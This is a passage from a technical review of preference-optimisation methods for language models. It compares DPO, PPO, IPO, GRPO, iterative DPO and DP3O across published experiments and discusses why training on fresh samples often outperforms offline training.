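The RRHF comparison was closer. Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF and PPO from the same 7B models with the same reward model. Starting from Alpaca, both methods reached an average reward of −1.03. Starting from LLaMA, RRHF reached −1.34 and PPO −1.62. The same reward model supplied the training signal and produced these scores, so the team also asked people to compare the two Alpaca policies. RRHF won 27 comparisons, tied 48 and lost 25.

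Excluding ties, RRHF won 52 percent of comparisons, but only 52 were decided, so the true figure could be between 39 and 65 percent. PPO was also at a disadvantage in tuning, because Yuan and colleagues took its settings from trlX, an open-source library that had used them for a 6B GPT-J model.

In a later test by another team, PPO did better than RRHF. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama-2-7B with each method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. On a reward model not used in training, PPO scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.523 for RRHF and 0.532 for the SFT model. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than the SFT model's in 58 percent of cases and worse in 13 percent. It rated RRHF's answers better than the SFT model's in 29 percent and worse in 34 percent. The researchers had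 tuned PPO carefully and included RRHF only as a baseline, so these results may understate what RRHF can do.

### A response that nobody compared

Like Rafailov and colleagues, Xu and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that DPO can favour one that nobody compared. They add what PPO would do with the same data, a single comparison in which y₁ beat y₂:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
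| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO aims for | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (π(y₂) / π(y₁))^β)

This loss falls to zero when π(y₂) does, even if the remaining probability goes to y₃, a response the reference model would never write. PPO can't favour y₃, because its ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so y₃'s probability stays at zero.

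The team proves a general version of this. Any policy that PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise that loss. By this argument, DPO can find every solution that exploits a reward model's errors, as well as others.

The example depends heavily on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability, whereas a real language model gives every text some probability. If the reference model gave y₃ a probability of one in a million and β were 0.1, PPO's ideal policy would favour y₃ over y₁ once the reward model scored it more than about 1.3 points higher. The proof also covers all policies with the lowest loss, while DPO training starts at the reference model and may never get near the bad ones.

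Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a small experiment. They trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and left many responses out of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one of the omitted responses from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some omitted responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### How much data, algorithm and reward model contribute

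Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the effect of the algorithm next to the effects of other choices. They started from the 13B SFT version of Tülu 2 and trained it with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a new reward model on each dataset and used the dataset's own prompts. The average score over 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before preference training and changed as follows:

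| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But switching from the worst dataset to the best raised DPO's score by 6.3 points, and DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four datasets. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from better preference pairs than from replacing DPO with PPO.

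The quality of the labels mattered even when the prompts and responses stayed the same. UltraFeedback includes an overall score for each response and separate scores for individual aspects of it. DPO scored 61.0 points when responses were ranked by the average of the separate scores, compared with 60.3 when they were ranked by the overall score.

A larger reward model improved best-of-16 sampling but made little difference to PPO. Picking the best of 16 samples improved the SFT model's results by 5.8 points with a 13B reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70B one. With the same change, PPO's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent.

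PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses. When it used prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, the policy scored 62 percent on GSM8K, compared with 46 percent for the SFT model. For general use, adding mathematics and programming prompts lowered the average score slightly, from 62.8 to 62.4. Ivison and colleagues therefore rank the four choices, from most to least important, as preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts.

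This is a strong test by the six conditions. Both methods used the same starting model and labels, and most of the benchmarks had no connection to the reward model. PPO used more computation because it generated and scored its own responses. The team found a similar difference with an 8B Llama 3 model and unchanged settings. DPO scored 64.1, PPO scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model scored 65.8.

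### Chat quality

The average over 11 benchmarks hides differences between kinds of tasks. On chat, the early evidence favours PPO. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to HH-RLHF prompts, it rated PPO's answer better in 42 percent of cases and DPO's in 30 percent. PPO's lead was smaller, at 36 to 28 percent, over iterative DPO, which trained on the policy's own responses and labels from a reward model.

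PPO led even without tuning. The untuned run scored 0.706 on an outside reward model, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues improved PPO by normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly moving the reference model towards the policy, but all three changes together raised its score only to 0.718.

Ivison and colleagues found mixed results when they compared PPO with DPO. PPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was an average of 3.4 points higher, but its lead was only 0.1 points on instruction following as a whole, which also includes a test of whether answers obey precise instructions. On truthfulness, PPO scored an average of 2.5 points lower than DPO.

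*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports a more tightly controlled test of online training on Reddit summaries. The offline and online policies were trained with the DPO loss from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same settings and number of updates. For the online policy, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked new samples. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries. A second offline pass over the data didn't close the gap, but training the finished offline policy online improved it further without new human labels. The two policies may not have been equally well tuned despite the identical settings, because the best β for old pairs may differ from the best one for new samples.

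*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found no consistent winner. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with three offline losses and four online algorithms, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. For each dataset, all methods started from the same SFT model, and the reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline policies. The hyperparameter search covered six values of β and four learning rates for DPO, and five values of β and three learning rates for PPO, RLOO and GRPO.

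| Method | HH-RLHF: win rate over the SFT model | HH-RLHF: score from an outside reward model | UltraFeedback: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.56 | 68.7% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.54 | 72.4% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 6.67 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.84 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.59 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.15 | 73.3% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 8.99 | 68.5% |

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the offline methods had an average win rate of 83.9 percent on HH-RLHF, and the online methods averaged 82.5 percent. On UltraFeedback, the offline methods averaged 71.0 percent and the online methods 71.3 percent. Within each group, win rates varied by more than the gap between the two averages.

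The choice of judge changes the ranking, so a researcher who used only one of these judges could easily have reported a clear winner. GPT-5.2 rated DPO and RLOO almost equally on HH-RLHF, but the outside reward model scored RLOO about 2 points higher. DAPO has the best score from that reward model but the lowest length-controlled win rate.

Across three seeds on HH-RLHF, the standard deviation of the win rate was 3.0 points for PPO and 0.5 for DPO. When the team trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, win rates were 65.8 percent for DPO, 64.8 for IPO, 63.2 for RLOO and 62.6 for GRPO. With 1,000 test prompts, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

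The offline methods achieved this with less computation. Excluding the SFT stage, the DPO run on HH-RLHF took 18.7 GPU-hours, GRPO 30.6 and PPO 58.1. Each online total includes 12.5 hours for training the reward model, so a developer who already had a suitable one would need no more GPU time for GRPO than for DPO. He and colleagues proposed their own method, which combines offline pairs with new samples, and found it better than both families. They therefore had less reason than most inventors of a method to favour one family over the other.

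### Where training starts

The starting model may help explain why DPO did better in some chat tests than in others. On HH-RLHF, He and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses in the dataset, so the pairs resembled what it would write. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, both with and without such a stage. The win rates are against each model family's original instruction-tuned version, with ties left out:

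| Starting point | Further training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original model | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| SFT model | None | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT model | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT model | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Without SFT, DPO improved neither model. Gemma's answers tied with the original model's in 507 of 800 comparisons, which suggests that training had changed little. Training on the reward from the same starting point clearly improved both models.

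After SFT, DPO did better with Qwen and training directly on the reward did much better with Gemma, so testing only one model would have given a misleading ranking. SFT alone had raised Qwen's win rate against the original model to 79.0 percent. DPO added only 3 points to that, while training on the reward lowered it to 73.8 percent. Because all policies were compared with the original models, the figures don't show how often DPO's answers would beat those of the reward-trained policy.

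### Safety

On safety, the result depends even more on how closely the pairs match the policy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, where experts had labelled responses for both helpfulness and safety. The training pairs favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Two public evaluation models, which had no part in the training, scored the results. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the model that SafeRLHF's creators had released:

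| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of equally safe or unsafe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

The first DPO run started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instructions, whose answers differed from those in SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised it by another 24 points, but made the policy less helpful. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that training on pairs of two refusals can weaken a model's refusals.

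Starting from the original Alpaca model, without the extra SFT stage, PPO reached 99.5 percent and was far more helpful than any DPO version in the table. Iterative DPO also learned from a reward model's labels on the policy's own responses, so training on such labels does not fully explain PPO's advantage. The evaluation models were built for the same dataset used in training, so they may share some of its biases.

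Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but nearly all of this lead came from one of five datasets, Chatbot Arena, in which volunteers seem to have often preferred toxic answers. Training on the Chatbot Arena data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. PPO did less damage with bad data but had no general advantage in safety.

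A recent test favours GRPO on a related problem, social bias. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7B model, with IPO, PPO and GRPO on about 21,000 prompts. Two of their benchmarks, BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts, measure how toxic a model's continuations are. The third, BBQ, measures how often the model avoids stereotypes by answering that a question can't be decided.

| Method | Toxicity, BOLD | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Correct answers, BBQ |
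|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0293 | 0.0282 | 27.5% |
| IPO | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.2% |
| PPO | 0.0268 | 0.0262 | 30.0% |
| GRPO, 2 responses per prompt | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 27.8% |
| GRPO, 4 responses per prompt | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.2% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.8% |

With two responses per prompt, GRPO did slightly worse than offline IPO on all three benchmarks. It did better only with four or more responses per prompt, so its advantage depended on extra computation as well as on new samples.

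The comparison was uneven in other ways too. Reddy and colleagues used the same learning rate for all methods instead of tuning each one. IPO learned from pairs of responses, while the reward model learned from AI ratings of a separate set of sentences. Some of those sentences came from BBQ, so the BBQ score isn't independent of the training signal. The toxicity results are more convincing, and GRPO also did best on toxicity with a 3B Llama model. Every method made the Llama model worse on BBQ.

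### Answers that a program can check

On programming and mathematics tasks where a program can test the answer, the online method does not need to train a reward model, and the policy cannot exploit such a model's errors. Results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about RLHF with learned rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Code Llama models. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the same tests labelled five programs sampled from the starting model for each problem. The table lists the share of problems solved within five attempts on APPS, a collection of programming exercises:

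| Model and difficulty | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B, introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B, introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34B, competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO never improved on the SFT model, even with nearly perfect labels. PPO did, but only with the two larger models.

Tuning had a much larger effect here than on dialogue. With a batch size of 64 and none of the three improvements, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems to 18.0 percent, about half of iterative DPO's, so a comparison at this setting would have clearly favoured DPO. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score to 38.1 percent, larger batches to 42.3, and the moving reference model to 44.4.

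The most extreme result comes from CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. For each problem, the policy wrote 1,000 programs and submitted 10 that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2 percent of the problems, PPO 22.4 percent, iterative DPO 3.2 percent and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had learned from the dataset's correct and incorrect programs and produced many meaningless fragments of code. This looks more like a collapsed run than a general limit of offline training, since Cai and colleagues later trained useful programming models with DPO on pairs of correct and failing programs.

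PPO with a learned reward also scored higher than DPO in programming. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, it led on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Much of this lead came from DPO making the policy worse. DPO scored below the SFT model's 45.1 on three datasets, while PPO never did. PPO's lead in reasoning averaged 1.3 points, possibly because the PPO models wrote out their intermediate steps far more often.

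More recent results on mathematics and statistics are mixed. Li found that SGRPO, an online method, beat DPO by 8.9 points with a 1.5B model. But the ranking of methods changed between 3B and 7B, so a result at one size may not hold at another. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted a 3B Llama model to statistics and reported better and more consistent results from DPO than from GRPO. They used Gemini, a much stronger model, to generate the response pairs, so DPO could learn from answers that the small policy might never have produced. GRPO can reinforce only answers that its policy already produces at least occasionally. A developer whose task has checkable answers should first sample a few dozen responses per problem from the SFT model. If the model sometimes succeeds, online training has correct answers to reinforce. If it almost never does, it is better to start with pairs from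 a stronger model.

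## Why training on fresh samples often helps

In several comparisons, policies trained on fresh samples gave better answers than policies trained with DPO, even though both methods draw on the same information about people's preferences. In the usual RLHF pipeline, the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly, and its scores for new samples are only guesses derived from those pairs. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, shows that processing data can't add information about their source. Whatever the reward model has learned about people's preferences must therefore come from the pairs or from the SFT model, and DPO has access to both.

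DPO's derivation matches every reward function with one best policy, so a policy can represent a reward function. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policies, whichever responses the dataset contains, if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum for both. Xu and colleagues' example of a response that only DPO can favour falls outside the theorem, because the reference model gives that response zero probability. If fresh samples help, real training must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and the explanations differ on which.

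### Responses that the dataset misses

As a policy changes, it starts to write responses unlike those in its dataset, and the dataset then has no pairs that could correct them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) turns this idea into a theorem about coverage, which means how well the dataset represents the responses a policy may write. In Raheja and Pochhi's summary, coverage depends on the quantity

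C(π) = average of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over responses y sampled from π

where μ is the distribution that generated the dataset. A large C(π) means that π often writes responses that are rare in the data. Global coverage requires C(π) to stay below a fixed limit for every possible policy, while partial coverage requires this only for the best policy. According to the theorem, offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, but online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

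Suppose the data are sampled from three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that always produces y₁ has C = 1/0.5 = 2, and one that always produces y₃ has C = 1/0.01 = 100. If y₁ is the best response, partial coverage holds with a limit of 2, but global coverage requires a limit of 100. If y₃ never appears in the data, no finite limit is enough for global coverage.

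The two conditions are much further apart for real text. Assume that the reference model wrote the data, that β = 0.1 and that all rewards lie within 1 point of each other. The best policy under the penalised objective then makes no response more than about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does, so its C is at most about 22,000. But a policy that always writes one response with a reference log-probability of −42 has C = e⁴², or about 2 × 10¹⁸. No real dataset has useful global coverage, so DPO lacks this guarantee in practice. It can still work well because training normally stops long before the policy becomes that extreme.

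Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration, since an online method can find good responses that the dataset lacks. This can't be the full reason if the reward model never receives new labels, because its scores for those responses are only guesses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives a more convincing reason. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. An online method can measure it on new samples, whereas an offline method can control it only where the dataset contains the policy's responses.

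Coverage probably explains only part of the gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that giving DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples doesn't fully close the gap, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Fresh samples also help when they come with new judgments, because the judgments add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that, with a fixed sampling policy, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of preferences and C is smaller when the sampling policy covers the best policy better. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. On-policy DPO can instead use about C preferences to make a first improvement and then sample from the improved policy, which has better coverage. But the analysis assumes real-time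 feedback, for example from an AI judge, so it doesn't explain why a reward model trained only on the old pairs should help.

### The same data in a different order

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations for the gap by changing only the source of the responses. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, 770-million-parameter policies, and four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model first relabelled all the pairs. The offline policies were trained directly on these pairs, while the online policies were trained on new samples, ranked throughout by a model fitted to the same pairs.

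Online and offline training both eventually over-optimise, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They used the gold model to score each policy against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts. Online training reached higher peak quality on all four datasets, even though only the offline runs had their settings tuned. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The comparison did not equalise computation, so it does not show which method is more efficient.

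One experiment tested whether online training works better because its data are more varied. Every pair from an online run was saved to make a fixed dataset. Training on this dataset in the original order repeats the online run, apart from rounding errors, because the policy starts from the same weights and sees the same batches. Training on it in random order gave results little better than training on the original offline pairs. The shuffled data came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits the small effect of short lags in asynchronous RLHF.

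The shuffled dataset contained all the responses and labels from the online run, so a lack of data can't explain this result. With shuffled data, the policy is trained from the first batch on responses that only a much later policy would write. This could weaken the KL-like restraint that Nguyen and colleagues found in DPO's h² term, which IPO's squared loss also contains.

Better responses did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairing the final policy's responses with those of an earlier online policy widened the quality gap between the two responses but worked no better. Results improved when the SFT model wrote at least one response in each pair. Raising the quality of a dataset may therefore help little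 if both responses are far from what the policy would write, which agrees with Geng and colleagues' failures with pairs from two strong generators.

Tang and colleagues also measured how well the policies ranked responses, by comparing each policy's implicit rewards for the two responses in a pair. Offline policies ranked about 60 to 70 percent of the training pairs correctly, while online policies ranked roughly half or fewer correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. An offline policy gets better at telling the same pairs apart because it trains on them repeatedly. An online policy trains on its own latest samples, which change as it improves, so it does not need to rank any fixed set well for its probability to keep moving towards better responses.

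The gap did not depend entirely on IPO. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, online training still led, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so data coverage could explain the gap. Coverage also seems to matter more for larger policies. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data came considerably closer to online training on two of three tasks, while training on the original pairs caught up much more slowly.

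### Judging a whole answer or choosing each word

A reward model judges a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that the reward model's task is often easier to learn. In the simple case with β = 1 and no reference model, the best policy gives each possible next token a a probability proportional to exp(Q), where

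Q(text so far, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over all responses y that begin with the text so far followed by a

Suppose there are four possible summaries. Three begin with "The" and have rewards of 0, 0 and 2, and one begins with "A" and has a reward of 2. Adding the exponentials of the rewards gives 1 + 1 + 7.4 = 9.4 for "The" and 7.4 for "A", so the best policy begins with "The" 56 percent of the time. This figure depends on all four rewards, whereas a reward model can score each summary without considering the others.

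DPO has to learn these token-level quantities directly from the pairs. RLHF first learns the simpler reward, then uses computation to find a policy that suits it. This limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, and searching this smaller set takes fewer pairs. The paper proves that offline training would find the same policy if developers could restrict it to the same set. The only known practical way to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

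The paper's comparison of DPO on old pairs and on new samples shows the size of the effect. It used Pythia models, and the win rates are against human-written Reddit summaries:

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with a second pass | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on SFT samples ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
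| DPO on human-labelled pairs, then on ranked samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper calls the last two rows online DPO, but the researchers sampled 25 responses to each prompt only once, before the training run, and paired the best with the worst. The fourth row is therefore offline training on the SFT model's own responses, like SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version, and the last row adds one round of iterative training. A reward model trained on the old pairs can thus improve the policy by about 6 points without running while the policy trains.

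Further tests make other explanations less likely. If new samples helped mainly by making optimisation easier, more of them should help more, but nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point at either model size. The gain also didn't depend on the variety of the human-labelled pairs. When GPT-4o labelled pairs sampled only from the 1.4B SFT model, DPO reached a win rate of 56.8 percent, and training on new, ranked samples from that policy raised it to 65.2 percent.

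The reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than the policies did, although both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. At 1.4B parameters, the reward model's validation likelihood was 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward and 0.567 for a version of the implicit reward without a reference model. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers used them to pick the best of many samples.

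If judging is easier than writing, a small judge should be enough for a large policy. A 1.4B reward model indeed picked the best summaries from a 6.9B policy about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. The theory also predicts that the benefit disappears when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that the policy had almost no planning to do. DPO scored 21.9 percent, and a further round on ranked samples raised this only to 23.2 percent.
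- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden human-written summary. An ideal judge would have to know the hidden text, and could then simply write it out. DPO scored 0.354 and the further round 0.352.

Both results match the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. The coverage theory also predicts a smaller gain for two-word summaries, because a dataset covers them far better than long ones. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the hidden summary will label new samples badly, so no method that relies on its labels should gain much.

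The theory also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited pairs, because even the harder task becomes learnable, but the experiments could not reach that point. In a separate test with different fractions of the dataset, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. For summaries, closing the gap probably requires many more pairs than the datasets in use contain.

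### Keeping the better judge, skipping the new samples

If part of the benefit comes from the separate judge, a developer could train the judge and use it on the existing responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* proposes one such method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). The paper distinguishes an explicit preference model, which is a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, from the implicit one inside a DPO policy.

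In a controlled experiment, researchers used a gold reward model built on Mistral 7B to label pairs from HH-RLHF. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models on these labels, starting from the same Pythia SFT checkpoints. The explicit models gave probabilities closer to the gold model's and were better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

They suggest that the implicit model is too flexible. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of a fitted preference model (measured by a distance between probabilities) is at most

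2 log(|F| / δ) / n

where |F| is the number of functions the model can choose from and n the number of pairs. A more flexible model therefore has a looser limit on its error. The bound covers finite sets of functions, so for neural networks it is only a guide. To compare flexibility directly, the researchers trained 1.4B models on randomly assigned labels. The implicit model memorised them almost perfectly in three passes, while the explicit model stayed at chance. This doesn't mean that reward models can't overfit, since Ouyang and colleagues saw theirs do so within a single pass. It does show that DPO memorised noise much faster under these settings.

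DP3O has three steps. The developer trains the explicit model on the pairs, stores its probability p̂ that the labelled winner of each pair really is better, and then trains the policy with the loss

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), where t = α + (1 − α) p̂

Here p = σ(βh) is the policy's implicit probability for the labelled winner. The target t is a soft label that mixes the original label with the explicit model's estimate. With α = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. Storing p̂ takes one number per pair, and the explicit model doesn't have to stay in memory while the policy trains.

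In the example pair from the comparison of losses, βh = 0.3 and p = 0.57. If p̂ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the target t is 0.8 and the loss is 0.614. The gradient is proportional to t − p, which is 0.23 here, compared with 0.43 under DPO. Once p passes 0.8, DP3O lowers it, whereas DPO would keep raising it. The ideal gap is finite, as in IPO, but it depends on how clear the preference in each pair seems to be.

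The researchers compared the methods on a 2.8B Pythia policy with 4,700 training prompts. The win rate below averages two comparisons by the gold model, one with the SFT model's responses and one with the dataset's preferred responses. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers flipped some of the labels:

| Method | Win rate | Training hours | Win rate, 30% flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped |
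|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26% | 0.92 | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| d-DPO, which fits reward scores | 64.59% | 1.54 | 55.26% | 37.83% |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 1.55 | 59.60% | 39.89% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.69% | 2.67 | 54.40% | 11.33% |

DP3O was less than 2 points behind iterative DPO in comparisons with the SFT model but almost 8 points behind in comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, so the paper overstates the result when it calls their performance comparable. On average, DP3O achieved half of iterative DPO's gain over DPO with about a third of the extra time, which is still a good trade-off. Softening all labels by the same amount did not help. CDPO and RDPO, which do this, scored 54.67 and 58.30 percent on the clean data.

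Label noise changed how the methods ranked. Iterative DPO turns the explicit model's estimates into definite labels and selects the pairs with the largest estimated difference. When that model was trained on badly corrupted labels, the policy got worse every round and ended far below the SFT model. DP3O's soft labels preserved the model's uncertainty, which mostly prevented damage but improved the policy only slightly. With 45 percent of labels flipped, the DP3O policy's responses beat the SFT model's 54 percent of the time.

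These experiments favour DP3O in that the gold model and the explicit model both follow Bradley-Terry. In a further test, an AI judge that doesn't follow this formula supplied the true preferences. The explicit model still predicted 82.4 percent of them correctly, and DP3O's policy won 77.1 percent of comparisons with its starting model. Soft labels from a small prompted language model gave a win rate of 70.4 percent.

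The researchers also trained larger models on UltraFeedback. They took the baseline scores from an earlier publication and left out length-normalised losses such as SimPO. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 12.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| d-DPO | 16.6% | 17.3% |
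| DP3O | 17.6% | 19.3% |

DP3O led the next best method by about 1 point on each model, a much smaller lead than in the controlled experiment. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 28.1 to 23.5 percent for Mistral and from 46.3 to 43.3 percent for Llama. SLiC-HF raised those scores to 33.7 and 48.8 percent.

### When offline training is enough

These explanations are largely compatible, and one of DP3O's ablations gives a rough idea of how their effects combine. When the researchers ran iterative DPO with the policy's implicit rewards as the judge, the win rate was 66.76 percent, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Replacing this judge with the explicit reward model added another 5.9 points. Fresh samples therefore helped even with the weaker judge, but the better judge contributed more in this experiment. Using the explicit model's soft labels in the iterative rounds raised the win rate to 74.25 percent.

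Tang and colleagues and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* disagree about whether sampling has value of its own. The latter points out that, given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. This is impossible with real text because the calculation would have to cover every possible response. Sampling is the practical way to transfer the reward model's judgments to the policy, and the shuffling experiment suggests the transfer works best with responses the current policy generates.

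Each explanation leads to a different prediction about when a developer can do without fresh samples:

| Explanation | Offline training should be enough when |
|---|---|
| The dataset misses responses that the policy writes | The SFT model wrote the pairs, and the policy stays close to it |
| Samples work best while they match the current policy | Training is short, so the policy changes little |
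| Judging is easier to learn than writing | Answers are very short, judging is as hard as writing, or pairs are extremely plentiful |
| A separate preference model fits the pairs better | The labels are already soft and come from an accurate judge |

The coverage explanation fits the chat and safety comparisons in which DPO did better when the starting model's answers resembled those in the dataset.

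Before paying for online training, a developer can check whether a reward model has learned anything that the finished DPO policy has not. They can train a reward model on the existing pairs, sample a few hundred pairs of responses from the policy, and have an independent judge label them. If the reward model's rankings match the judge's labels much more often than the policy's implicit rewards do, the reward model has learned something useful. Soft labels are the least expensive way to use what it has learned, and ranking new samples is the next step. If both match the judge's labels about equally often, new samples scored by the same reward model will probably add little, and the budget is better spent on new judgments.

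## Refreshing the rankings and combining methods

A developer can keep the simple offline training code and still give the policy fresher data by preparing the dataset more than once. One round of this iterative training has four steps:

1. The latest policy samples several responses to each prompt in the next part of the prompt set.
2. A reward model, a ranking model or a program ranks the responses.
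3. The code forms preference pairs and stores them, along with the reference log-probabilities if the loss needs them.
4. The policy trains offline on the stored pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

The developer also has to choose the reference model for each round. Keeping the original SFT model holds the policy near its starting point. Replacing it with the latest policy loosens this restraint because the changes from each round compound. DPO's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If every round reached its optimum for the same reward, three rounds with a replaced reference would multiply the original probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(3r/β), the same as a single round with a third of the β.

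### One, three or a hundred refreshes

Suppose a developer has 38,400 prompts, samples eight responses to each and trains on batches of 128 prompts, which makes 300 updates. One GPU can generate 256 responses at a time. The table counts the first round of generation as a refresh and measures the age of a sample in updates since the policy that wrote it:

| Refreshes | Prompts per round | Responses per round | GPUs that a round can fill | Average age | Greatest age |
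|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,400 | 307,200 | 1,200 | 149.5 | 299 |
| 3 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 400 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 384 | 3,072 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

All three schedules generate the same number of responses. Refreshing three times instead of once cuts their average age by two thirds, and each round still has enough work for 400 GPUs, far more than most developers have. With 100 refreshes, the data are almost on-policy, but each round has only enough work for 12 GPUs.

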